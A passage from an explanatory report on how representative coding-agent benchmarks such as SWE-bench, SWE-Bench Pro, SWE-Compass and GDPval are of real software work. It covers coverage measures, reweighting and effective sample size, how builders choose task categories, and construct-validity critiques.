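Nagappan and colleagues illustrate this with 50 projects that differ in lines of code and number of developers. Project A resembles seven others, so it covers eight of the 50, or 16%. Adding project B, which is very different from A, raises coverage to 36%, while adding project C instead, which is close to A, raises it only to 18%.

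They then applied the measure to 20,028 active open-source projects, using seven properties. Covering half of them took 392 well-chosen projects, and covering all of them took 5,030. The 207 listed projects that appeared in two years of papers at two leading conferences covered 9.15% of the population, but at least 91% on each property taken alone. They included small projects, old projects and projects in most languages, but few of the possible combinations. Nagappan and colleagues use low coverage to show where a study's results may apply and where someone should test them next, and don't treat it as a fault in the study.

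The same calculation would work for coding tasks, with properties such as the kind of work, the language and the size of the change, but it would not show whether the proportions are right. If the only property is the kind of work, a benchmark of 499 bug fixes and one refactoring covers both kinds as fully as one with 250 of each. Nagappan and colleagues titled an earlier technical report on the subject *Representativeness in Software Engineering Research* (2012). The later paper has "Diversity" in its title, but one table caption still describes coverage scores as representativeness.

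### Representative of which work?

Designers have to name the target population before they can match or cover it. The standard warning is the American magazine *Literary Digest*'s attempt to predict the 1936 presidential election. According to section 3.3.1, *Representation*, of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, the magazine wanted to learn about voters but took most of its names from telephone directories and car registrations, which over-represented wealthier people. Zhao recounts that it received 2.4 million replies and predicted 57% for Alfred Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 62%. Zhao adds that Bryson disputed this account in 1976 and attributed the error to the people who never replied. Under either explanation, the people who replied did not represent voters, despite their large number.

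Issue-derived benchmarks draw their tasks from the record of merged code changes. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls this record selective because abandoned work and emergency repairs may not appear in it, and a requirement for tests favours code that already has good ones. Jarmak advises starting from the claim the benchmark is meant to support. If a tool is supposed to fix failing tests, its benchmark should sample actual failures, including those that nobody fixed.

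The designer also has to choose a unit for counting the work, such as tasks or hours. For SWE-bench Verified, reviewers estimated how long each task would take an engineer, and only 45 of the 500 tasks have an estimate above one hour. Those 45 are 9% of the tasks but make up about 40% of the working time, if each task takes the middle of its estimated range and the three longest take six hours each.

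An invented example shows how far the choice can shift a task mix. In one month, a team fixes 70 bugs at one hour each, builds 20 features at eight hours each, and answers ten questions about how the code works at half an hour each. Each fix produces one merged change, each feature produces two, and the questions produce none. Feature work costs $80 an hour and all other work costs $50 an hour.

| Kind of work | Share of requests | Share of merged changes | Share of hours | Share of pay |
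|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 70% | 64% | 30% | 21% |
| New features | 20% | 36% | 68% | 77% |
| Questions about the code | 10% | 0% | 2% | 2% |

All four columns describe the same month. Counting requests suits an estimate of how likely an agent is to satisfy the next request. Counting hours or pay suits an estimate of how much working time or labour cost an agent could take over. Merged changes are easy to collect from a repository, but they leave out the questions.

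### The score for a stated mix

Once the shares are known, the score for the target population is a weighted average:

score = Σ w_c × p_c

Here p_c is the agent's resolve rate on the benchmark's tasks in category c, and w_c is again that category's share of the target population. Computing a score this way is called *reweighting*. The ordinary resolve rate is the same sum with the benchmark's own shares as the weights.

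Suppose agent A completes 90% of bug fixes and 50% of other work, while agent B completes 80% and 65%.

| Bug fixes as a share of the work | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 78.5% | A by 7.5 points |
| 60% | 74% | 74% | tie |
| 40% | 66% | 71% | B by 5 points |

A is 10 points better at bug fixes and 15 points worse at everything else. If w is the share of bug fixes, A's lead in points is 10w − 15(1 − w), or 25w − 15, so the agents tie when w is 60% and A leads when it is higher. For the invented team, A therefore leads when tasks are weighted by requests or merged changes, and B leads when they are weighted by hours or pay. This assumes that each agent does as well on questions as on features, and that its success within a category doesn't depend on how long the task is. The mix can change which agent leads only because neither is better in every category.

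Reweighting corrects only the shares of the chosen categories. It assumes that the benchmark's bug fixes are like those in the target population, which may be untrue if the benchmark draws on popular Python libraries and the target population is a company's work on old banking software. Reweighting also doesn't improve construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is meant to measure.

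Survey researchers also have no settled answer about which properties to adjust for. Zhao compares three national mental health surveys. The American survey adjusted for seven characteristics, including race and region; the German survey adjusted for four, including employment; and the Australian survey adjusted for none. A benchmark designer could weight tasks by kind of work, language, repository or difficulty, and might get a different score each time.

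### What reweighting costs

A weighted score is less certain when it depends heavily on a few tasks. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, give the standard formula for the variance of a weighted average. For pass rates it becomes

variance = Σ w_c² × p_c(1 − p_c) / n_c

where n_c is the number of benchmark tasks in category c. The square root of the variance is the standard error.

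Suppose a benchmark has 450 bug fixes and 50 other tasks, and bug fixes make up 40% of the target population. The 50 other tasks then determine 60% of the score, and each counts 13.5 times as much as a bug fix. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted tasks that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

where w_i is the weight of a single task. In this case,

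n_eff = 1 / (0.4²/450 + 0.6²/50) ≈ 132

After reweighting, the 500 tasks give about as much precision as 132 equally weighted tasks. CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* expresses the same rule in terms of variance, which grows by a factor of one plus the relative variance of the weights. Here that factor is 3.8, which nearly doubles the margin of error.

Kalton and colleagues warn that Kish's formula assumes results vary equally within every category. Results vary more when the pass rate is near 50% than when it is near 90%, and both agents' pass rates are closer to 50% on the scarce tasks. The full variance formula gives an effective size of about 122 for either agent, so Kish's figure is slightly too high.

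The loss affects the comparison between A and B. With bug fixes at 90% of the work, A leads by 7.5 points with a standard error of about 2.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. At 40%, B leads by 5 points with a standard error of about 5.9, so its lead could easily be due to which 50 tasks the builders happened to include. These figures assume the two agents' results are independent, and comparing them task by task would probably reduce the uncertainty somewhat. A benchmark with 200 bug fixes and 300 other tasks would reduce the standard error more, to about 2.8 points at the 40% mix.

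When the mismatch is mild, reweighting loses little precision. Weighting the 100 tasks in *Pairing Matters* to match the repository shares of SWE-bench Verified would leave an effective sample of about 86 tasks. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), which compares what agents did with what they reported, used weights between 0.88 and 2.38 to correct for oversampling important details. The weighting changed its main measure by less than 0.01 from the unweighted value of 0.416.

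Reweighting can also remove a large distortion if the population's shares are known. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in "skills", packages of instructions that people add to agents. Skills with bundled scripts were 11.5% of the full collection but 40% of the sample, because the researchers wanted enough of them to study. The flaw rate was 38.7% in the raw sample but 27.3% after weighting for scripts and for the site each skill came from, close to the 26.1% that an automatic scan found in the full collection.

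If a category has no tasks at all, there is no pass rate to put in the formula, and no weight can supply one. Shi and colleagues labelled 1,531 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, and every one fell under the broad heading of programming. Among the recorded coding requests with a task-type label, programming made up only 53.1%. The other 46.9% belonged to types of work that these benchmarks don't contain. (Shi and colleagues' table gives a larger distance, 0.72, apparently because it counts requests without a label as one more missing category.)

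An agent that completes 80% of the programming requests might complete none of the others or all of them, so its success rate over all the labelled requests could be anywhere from 42% to 89%. The range is rough because a language model assigned the labels and left about half of the coding requests without a task type. Narrowing it would require testing the agent on tasks from the missing categories. Without those tasks, the builders can report the 80% as a score for programming requests only.

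## How do designers choose task categories and argue that they are representative?

The categories in a benchmark depend largely on where its builders get their tasks. Some filter tasks from the history of software projects. Others plan the categories first, pay engineers to write tasks, or choose work by what people pay for it. Builders may call the result realistic, diverse or representative, and support the claim with figures such as the number of repositories or the average size of a change.

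### Filtering the history of software projects

Jimenez and colleagues set no task categories for SWE-bench. They started from the 100 most downloaded Python packages of August 2023 and chose 12 repositories. Any merged change from those repositories could become a task if it passed the filters. The resulting issues are mostly bug reports and feature requests.

The filters gave Django more than a third of the score, although nobody chose that weight. Django and the plotting library Matplotlib each supplied about 18% of the pull requests that Jimenez and colleagues collected, but Django ended up with 850 of the 2,294 tasks (37%) and Matplotlib with 184 (8%). Django's pull requests were more likely than Matplotlib's to both resolve an issue and change the tests (17% against 6%). Those that did were also more likely to run properly and turn a failing test into a passing one (30% against 17%).

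Requiring a test that fails before the change and passes after it excludes most pure refactoring, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Jimenez and colleagues also dropped tasks whose tests call functions or classes that first appear in the fix, because an agent can't be expected to guess their names. This filter likely removed a larger share of new features than of bug fixes, since new features probably introduce new names more often. It missed some cases, including the Pylint task with the function `get_annotation`. Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified, which adds a human check for clear issues and fair tests, as a "somewhat biased subset of real-world coding".

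*SWE-rebench V2* (2026) applies the same method on a much larger scale, starting with 29.5 million pull requests from 145,000 repositories. Requiring tests removed a large fraction of them, and requiring a linked issue as well cut the pool by nearly a factor of ten. It therefore also includes tasks made from pull requests without an issue, with requests generated from the pull request's description and code. The drawback is that no user wrote these requests.

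For SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues also accepted only public repositories with a copyleft licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. They expected AI companies to keep such code out of their training data. The researchers bought the private codebases from start-ups.

They also aimed for at least 50 tasks per repository and capped the number at 100, so no project can dominate as Django does in SWE-bench. The public part averages 66 tasks per repository and the held-out part 72. The start-up part has 276 tasks from 18 repositories, about 15 each, so the 50-task minimum cannot apply there.

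None of these rules sets the proportion of tasks that any kind of work should make up. Deng and colleagues describe the public tasks as a mix of feature requests and bug fixes, involving optimisation, security, user interfaces and server code.

### Filling a planned grid

*SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) chose its categories first and then looked for tasks to fill them. Its grid has eight task types, eight programming scenarios (such as databases, security and machine learning) and ten languages.

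To find the types and scenarios, the researchers collected discussions about code from GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. A language model labelled the discussions, starting from four popular topics. The researchers then grouped the labels and used a model to add, change or delete some of them. They repeated this until the list stopped changing much, which took five rounds. Another model or other starting topics might still have led to different types.

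Next they gathered about 50,000 pull requests from popular, actively maintained repositories. Getting the old code to run was the main obstacle. Automatic builds succeeded for about 2% of the pull requests, and repairs by 30 experts raised this to about 8%, or some 4,000 working environments. From these they built 2,000 tasks, using different methods for different types:

| Task type | Tasks | Where the tasks came from |
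|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | about 550 | Changes that resolved an error or a failing test |
| Feature enhancement | 224 | Changes that extended an existing component |
| Feature implementation | 212 | Changes that added a new module or function |
| Test writing | just over 200 | Changes that came with more than five new test functions |
| Code understanding | just over 200 | Questions that GPT-5 wrote about a change |
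| Performance optimisation | 201 | Changes that improved running time by more than 30% |
| Configuration and deployment | 200 | Working set-up files that the builders broke on purpose |
| Refactoring | 174 | Changes that improved the structure but not the behaviour |

The counts are inferred from the paper's results. Each resolve rate is a whole number of solved tasks divided by the number of tasks of that type, and all 15 published rates for feature implementation are consistent with a total of 212 tasks. The three approximate counts are estimated from the models' overall averages.

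Seven of the benchmark's task types are close in size, but bug fixing has more than twice as many tasks as any other type. Xu and colleagues nevertheless call the benchmark well balanced across task types. There are 640 combinations of type, scenario and language, with about three tasks each on average, far too few to score each one separately.

Xu and colleagues also used the same scheme to label 2,480 tasks from five existing benchmarks, and compared the share of each task type with its share among GitHub issues and pull requests. The comparison helps show which types the older benchmarks lack, but it cannot justify the proportions in SWE-Compass, because the builders sampled for balance across task types and adjusted only the programming language weights to match real-world practice.

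### Paying engineers to write tasks

Engineers who write tasks from scratch don't have to find suitable pull requests. Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 such tasks. According to Epoch AI, they span 91 active open-source repositories, their solutions have never been added to those projects, and hand-written checks test what the program does rather than how the agent wrote it. *MemTrace* (2026) lists 35 tasks in TypeScript, 34 in Python, 34 in Go, 5 in JavaScript and 5 in Rust.

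One DeepSWE task is to extend ABS, a small programming language, so that a programmer can take every second or third item of a list. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article on newer benchmarks, describes DeepSWE as a test of implementing features. *RealSWE* (2026), which considered reusing DeepSWE's tasks, reports a consistent result: only 19 met its selection criterion, and all 19 were feature requests.

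Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, chose three kinds of work because other benchmarks concentrate on bug fixes and features:

| Kind of work | Tasks | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a codebase | 124 | Architecture, causes of faults, onboarding, security, use of interfaces and libraries |
| Writing tests | 90 | Unit, integration and acceptance tests |
| Refactoring | 70 | Breaking up large pieces of code, changing interfaces, extracting shared code, moving code |

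The questions require the agent to run the software as well as read its code. In one, a newcomer to the monitoring software Grafana asks what determines the alert system's next action when checks are falling behind and a data source stops responding. The agent has to reproduce these conditions, report what it observed, and repeat the experiment under normal load.

Experts wrote all the problem statements in SWE Atlas, but the refactoring tasks are based on real merged pull requests. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that they left out other important work, including infrastructure and networking, and any task that takes several exchanges with a user.

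Terminal-Bench covers command-line work more generally. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, written and checked by hand. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a worked solution. An agent may have to compile a program, train a model or configure a system. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) counts 16 categories, including security, scientific computing, data science and games, so each has fewer than six tasks on average.

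Commissioning tasks lets builders control the mix, and new tasks are less likely to be in a model's training data. The mix then depends on what the builders ask for and what the engineers think of. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) relied most on outside engineers, with members of the freelance network Toptal designing, building and verifying every task. Their experience is a reason to expect the tasks to be plausible, but not to expect any particular ratio of bug fixes to features.

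### Choosing work by its price

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer uses jobs that people paid for. The survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes it as more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth over $1 million in total. The engineering jobs range from minor bug fixes to a $32,000 feature, and end-to-end tests check the agent's code. In the managerial jobs, the agent chooses among technical proposals, and its choice counts as correct if it matches the original hiring manager's.

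Because each job has a price, models can be scored by money earned as well as by pass rate. The average job is worth roughly $700, so the $32,000 feature adds as much to total earnings as about 45 average jobs, though it counts as only one job in the pass rate. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the engineering jobs and 44.9% of the managerial ones, which would have earned it $403,000.

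SWE-Lancer's task prices come from a market rather than the builders' judgement, so they are a good basis for claims about paid work on Upwork. Companies probably keep other work for their own staff, especially work that requires long familiarity with their code, and SWE-Lancer offers little evidence about that work.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to the wider economy. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it selected the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital, for a total of 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, with 30 per occupation in the full set and five per occupation in the public set of 220.

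GDPval therefore uses pay to choose occupations but not to weight them. American software developers earn about $239 billion a year in total, roughly 130 times the $1.8 billion earned by concierges, yet both occupations supply 30 tasks. A plain average over GDPval gives each occupation equal weight, so it would need reweighting to describe the economy. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 further occupations under the name GDPWorks and describes them as "not a GDP-weighted sample".

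The same approach would be difficult to use for weighting tasks within software development. O\*NET, the US labour department's database of occupations, usually rates how frequent and how important each task in an occupation is. Patwardhan and colleagues found no such ratings for software developers, so they counted the listed tasks instead. A benchmark designer who wanted to weight bug fixes, features and reviews by their economic value would need data from another source.

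### Realistic, diverse or representative?

Realism is a property of single tasks. A task is realistic if a real project needed the work or plausibly could have. Diversity and representativeness are properties of the whole set, and only representativeness depends on a target population. The builders' own wording often runs the three together:

| Source | Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Jimenez and colleagues | "a realistic software engineering setting" | Issues and fixes from real projects |
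| Deng and colleagues | "we prioritize diversity and representativeness" | Maintained projects from several fields, with a limit on tasks from each |
| Xu and colleagues | "a rigorous and representative evaluation framework" | Balance across types, scenarios and languages |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | "equally prevalent in professional software engineering" | Two sources on the use of coding agents |
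| Patwardhan and colleagues | "allows for representativeness of tasks across occupations" | Official lists of occupational tasks |

Jimenez and colleagues make the most modest claim, and their evidence supports it. Deng and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that their benchmark is diverse. To show that it is representative, they would also need to know what share of companies' work each kind of task makes up, and show that the benchmark has similar shares.

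Xu and colleagues aimed for balance, so by "representative" they probably mean that the set includes every type of task they found. A high average on SWE-Compass would suggest broad ability, but the bug-fixing score would be more useful to a team that mostly fixes bugs.

Raghavendra and colleagues claim that questions, tests and refactoring are as common as bug fixes and features. Their two sources, a collection of recorded agent sessions and a technical report on a coding model, cover what people ask agents to do. Engineers may spend their own time differently, for instance if they delegate the dull tasks.

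Designers can also claim that their repositories, rather than their tasks, are representative. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a set of 1,632 issues in seven languages, calls its repositories "representative of real-world, production-level codebases". The builders selected repositories with more than 500 stars (users' bookmarks on GitHub), at least six months of active maintenance, and automated testing. These are sensible signs that the code is usable, but much production code is private and has no stars, and some has hardly any tests.

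### What the supporting statistics show

**Repositories and languages.** A benchmark that draws on many repositories gives little advantage to a model that knows one project well. Datacurve makes this argument for DeepSWE, where the median repository supplies one task, according to a talk summary by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026). The number of repositories can overstate the variety if a few of them supply most of the tasks. By Kish's formula for effective sample size, SWE-bench's 12 repositories provide about as much variety as five repositories with equal numbers of tasks. The same formula gives about 3.6 for DeepSWE's five languages.

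An even spread across repositories shows only that the tasks come from varied sources. A benchmark could take one task from each of 91 repositories and still contain nothing but feature requests. The 124 questions in SWE Atlas come from just 11 codebases (*AgentRadio*, 2026), but they test a skill that most benchmarks with more repositories leave out.

Deng and colleagues, who built SWE-Bench Pro, point out that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines, while work in industry often involves hundreds. The average of 107.4 lines in SWE-Bench Pro is good evidence that its changes are larger, although the average is higher partly because they set a minimum size. If small changes are common in a company's work, leaving them out makes the benchmark harder but less like that work. To show that the benchmark matches industry work, they would need the distribution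 of change sizes at such companies. An average would not be enough because one large patch can shift it. For example, a single 5,888-line patch raises SWE-bench's average from about 30.2 lines to 32.8.

Size is also an unreliable guide to difficulty. In SWE Atlas, agents generally did worse as refactorings grew, but their scores rose slightly for those above 571 lines. Raghavendra and colleagues explain that many of the largest tasks are mass renamings, which require a lot of mechanical editing but little thought.

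Benchmark designers have cited both long and short task descriptions as signs of realism. Jimenez and colleagues contrast SWE-bench's detailed issues, which average 195 words, with the short, contrived problems of earlier benchmarks. Snorkel AI, however, says in *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) that people write briefly to senior engineers. The benchmark's website shows two instructions side by side. One is a 6,008-character SWE-Bench Pro instruction to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, and it names about 39 pieces of code. The other, a "realistic" instruction of 639 characters, names none.

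The content of a task prompt matters more than its character count. When Deng and colleagues removed the added requirements and function names from their tasks, GPT-5's resolve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. The shorter prompts may be closer to how people write, but some of the fall comes from tests that reject valid solutions with different names. Snorkel AI tries to avoid this by having an agent write tests that adapt to each solution. Whether 639 characters is typical depends on who is making the request, and one pair of examples isn't enough to establish it.

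Estimates of how long each task would take a person let readers weight tasks by hours, which they can't do reliably from line or character counts. Deng and colleagues say that their tasks may take a professional hours to days. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate a median of four hours per task in the full GDPval set and 605 hours for the longest task.

These time estimates can vary a lot with the method and the people asked. For the 220 public GDPval tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues report a median of five hours, while *Joules-to-GDP* reports 2.34 hours for an expert working alone. A claim about how many hours of work an agent could take over might therefore change by a factor of about two depending on which estimate it uses. The estimates also don't distinguish between kinds of work, so a day of debugging counts the same as a day of building a new feature.

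A chart of task categories comes closest to supporting a claim of representativeness, because it shows what share of the benchmark each category makes up. Readers also need those shares for the target population, labeled by the same rules. Consistent labeling is hard, as Xu and colleagues' paper shows. Its appendix classifies all 731 of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks as bug fixes, while another table in the paper lists four task types for the benchmark. Deng and colleagues present the benchmark's Google Books task as a feature request, and it does not appear to fix a bug.

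Measured coverage also depends on how finely the categories are divided. The public GDPval tasks cover 26 of the 41 broad work activities in O\*NET (63%), but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks listed for the chosen occupations (14%). A designer who reports only the first figure makes the set look much more complete. Designers of coding benchmarks face the same choice, since they can treat "bug fixing" as one category or divide it by cause, language and part of the system.

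Patwardhan and colleagues also asked professionals to rate how representative each task was of their occupation, and the average across the full set was 4.43 out of 5. These ratings are better evidence of realism than a count of repositories or lines because they come from people who do the work. But the experts rated the tasks one at a time, so their ratings don't establish that the mix is right. An accountant could give full marks to each of five tax returns even if the set contained no audits.

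## What does the evaluation literature object to in these claims?

The professionals who rated GDPval's tasks one at a time could vouch for each task but not for the whole set. Psychologists have long had a similar difficulty with tests of personality, and researchers who study AI evaluation have borrowed their vocabulary. A *construct* is a property that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or skill in software engineering. Construct validity, or how well a score measures such a property, has several parts, and a benchmark can do well on one and badly on another:

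| Part | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | The tasks cover every important part of the construct | A benchmark of "software engineering" has no design work or code review |
| Convergent validity | Scores agree with other measures of the same construct | Two bug-fixing benchmarks rank the same agents differently |
| Discriminant validity | Scores agree less with measures of other constructs | A bug-fixing benchmark ranks models exactly as a history quiz does |
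| Predictive validity | Scores predict later results that depend on the construct | Developers save no more time with high-scoring agents than with low-scoring ones |

A benchmark *underrepresents* its construct (what it is meant to measure) when it leaves out an important part. A benchmark that covers every part can have good content validity and still get the proportions of the work wrong. A score can also depend on something outside the construct, such as whether the agent happens to guess the function name that a hidden test expects.

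### Testing the labels

Few benchmark builders check whether their benchmark agrees with others that are supposed to measure the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) did this for 56 benchmarks of ability and safety, using 53 models. The researchers dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings because of answer formats. Among the rest, a "knowledge" benchmark and a "reasoning" benchmark ranked the models about as similarly as two benchmarks with the same label did. Summarisation was the only ability they examined that could be distinguished from the others by these rankings. They did not correct for a general ability that might raise a model's results on everything, so knowledge and reasoning may still be different skills that tend to improve together.

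They also asked what makes two benchmarks rank models alike. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they distinguished only between scoring by a language model and scoring by any other method, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

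A single benchmark can also measure something other than what it is meant to measure. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy match their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

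All of these benchmarks require a single response, so the study provides no direct evidence about coding agents. But the effect of format is a reason for caution. Two coding benchmarks may produce similar results partly because both use hidden tests, and a third that uses a language model as a judge may produce different results even if it requires the same skill.

### Can a finite set of tasks stand for a general ability?

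The broadest objection, that a finite benchmark cannot measure general ability, predates coding agents. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to show everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, a room for things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

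Their main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. People treated high scores on them as progress towards "visual understanding" or "language understanding". Raji and colleagues object that nobody derived the tasks from a theory of those abilities. GLUE's builders collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped tasks with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for models to improve. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". They don't think adding tasks would help, because a larger collection still couldn't cover everything in the world.

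A poll of a thousand people can estimate the views of millions if there is a list of voters to draw from, so the objection seems too strong if it rests on the tasks being finite. The problem is that no such list exists for "language understanding" or "coding ability". Coding benchmarks therefore use practical criteria to choose tasks, as GLUE did. SWE-bench started from the most downloaded Python packages, and SWE-Bench Pro left out changes of ten lines or fewer. These choices make sense for someone who needs working tests and hard tasks, but they don't follow from any account of what a software engineer has to be able to do.

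A builder can reply that a narrow claim needs only narrow coverage, and Raji and colleagues agree. They recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, and point out that the shared tests of the 1980s were of this kind, covering speech recognition and machine translation. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) otherwise argues against benchmarks, but accepts them where the task is itself the goal, as in reading medical scans.

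So the objection barely weakens the claim that an agent resolves 60% of a certain kind of issue in 12 Python libraries, but it is much more serious for a claim about software engineering, which is what "SWE" stands for in many benchmark names.

### How common are these weaknesses?

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, searched titles and abstracts for keywords, and had a language model screen the results. Twenty-nine experts then made the final selection and answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

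Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the tasks came from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27.0% used such datasets for some of their tasks. (Elsewhere the paper appears to give 27.0% as the total for both groups.) Only 17.1% drew any of their tasks at random, and 7.0% drew all of them at random.

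Convenient sources can subtly distort a benchmark's scores. Some mathematics benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American competition that bans calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would do with awkward numbers. Benchmarks built from a project's issues have a similar problem, because the project's developers had already decided which changes deserved a test.

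The low rate of random sampling is less worrying than it looks because 55.2% of the benchmarks used targeted sampling for at least some of their tasks, meaning that the builders mapped out the possible tasks and deliberately chose among them. This is a reasonable way to cover a subject, but it can't show how often an agent would succeed on a typical piece of work.

The lack of statistics is harder to excuse. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ by 0.3 points on DeepSWE's 113 tasks, which is less than one task, but a ranked list still places one above the other.

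Bean and colleagues' percentages are approximate. Two people reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 25 of the benchmarks (5.7%) were for code generation. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it ended before the release of the nine coding benchmarks in the latest model reports.

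In *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025) review a much larger sample of 672 code benchmarks published from 2014 to 2025, up from 274 in the paper's first version. They found no sign of a quality check for 46% of the 672 and no attempt to deal with contamination for 79.8%. About two thirds of the evaluations ran only once, although a model's answers vary from run to run.

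Cao and colleagues also closely studied 30 highly cited and recent benchmarks. Six had no stated target ability, and seven had no stated practical use. When they surveyed 49 researchers, more than 15% did not know that a benchmark's data should match its intended scope. Some benchmarks may therefore be unrepresentative because their builders never considered representativeness.

Cao and colleagues warn that flawed benchmarks are multiplying, but they also report that the proportion of benchmarks with good practices has been rising. By their count, 123 new benchmarks in 2025 didn't account for *code coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run. That is nearly as many as in the previous ten years combined, but people also released far more benchmarks in 2025 than before. The count treats a check as missing whenever the paper didn't mention it, so it probably includes some benchmarks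 whose builders did the check without reporting it, though readers had no way to know.

### What do the newest coding benchmarks claim to measure?

Berndt and colleagues examined what construct each of the nine benchmarks in the reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon was supposed to measure, and how. One of them gathered this from the papers and blog posts that introduced the benchmarks, with help from a language model. They dropped FrontierSWE because its blog post had too little information, which left eight benchmarks.

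Only two of the eight benchmarks, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, explicitly state the construct they are meant to measure, which Berndt and colleagues summarise as software engineering capability in both cases. They inferred labels for the other six from the task descriptions, such as "software development capability" for SWE-Bench Pro, "bug fixing capability" for SWE-bench Multimodal and "web development capability" for Vibe Code Bench. Seven of the eight report a task pass rate, and Vibe Code Bench reports the share of workflows that succeed.

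Berndt and colleagues doubt that such scores can support the broader labels. An agent whose code passes tests has shown that it can implement a change, but not necessarily that it can work out what users need, design a system, review someone else's code or keep an old program running. A benchmark that leaves these tasks out would underrepresent software engineering, however realistic its other tasks are.

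They also checked which facts the builders record about each task. FrontierCode's data are not public, so this part covers seven benchmarks. Six record the repository, four record the programming language, and only two record any measure of difficulty. Benchmarks that categorize tasks also do so differently. SWE-Atlas sorts its tasks by kind of work, while SWE-Bench Pro's labels include areas of knowledge such as databases and authentication. A team that wants to reweight a score to match its own work needs a label on every task, and weights made for one benchmark may not fit another.

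This study is small and preliminary, and its sample depends on what three companies chose to report. The researchers worded six of the eight labels themselves, so part of the mismatch between broad constructs and narrow scores comes from labels that the builders never used. Berndt and colleagues say they found possible threats to validity but did not show any benchmark to be invalid. They did not audit how the builders had validated their benchmarks or test how well scores agree with other measures. The finding that holds up best is that most builders don't say what ability the score is for, so nobody can check whether the tasks cover it.

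### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to report how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what precautions they took against leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. They would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

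OpenAI's two audits fall short of this standard. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't exclude the broken tasks and recompute old scores. Companies' private benchmarks are even harder to check. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about how it had chosen or checked the tasks.

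A company has good reason to keep its tasks secret, because published tasks can end up in models' training data. But it could publish the number of tasks, the share in each category and the results of an outside review without revealing the tasks themselves.

Jarmak sets three conditions for treating a passing score as evidence of ability: the benchmark matches the intended work, the agent did not already have access to the solution, and the test rejects incorrect work. Ganhotra's disclosures bear mainly on access and on the tests, so the rule would help less with whether the benchmark matches the intended work. A benchmark whose audit trail shows no problems could still consist entirely of small bug fixes, so the trail should also include the task mix.

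### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Even a well-chosen set of realistic tasks gives a misleading score if the grading is unrealistic. In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared test results with human review on 18 issues from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue.

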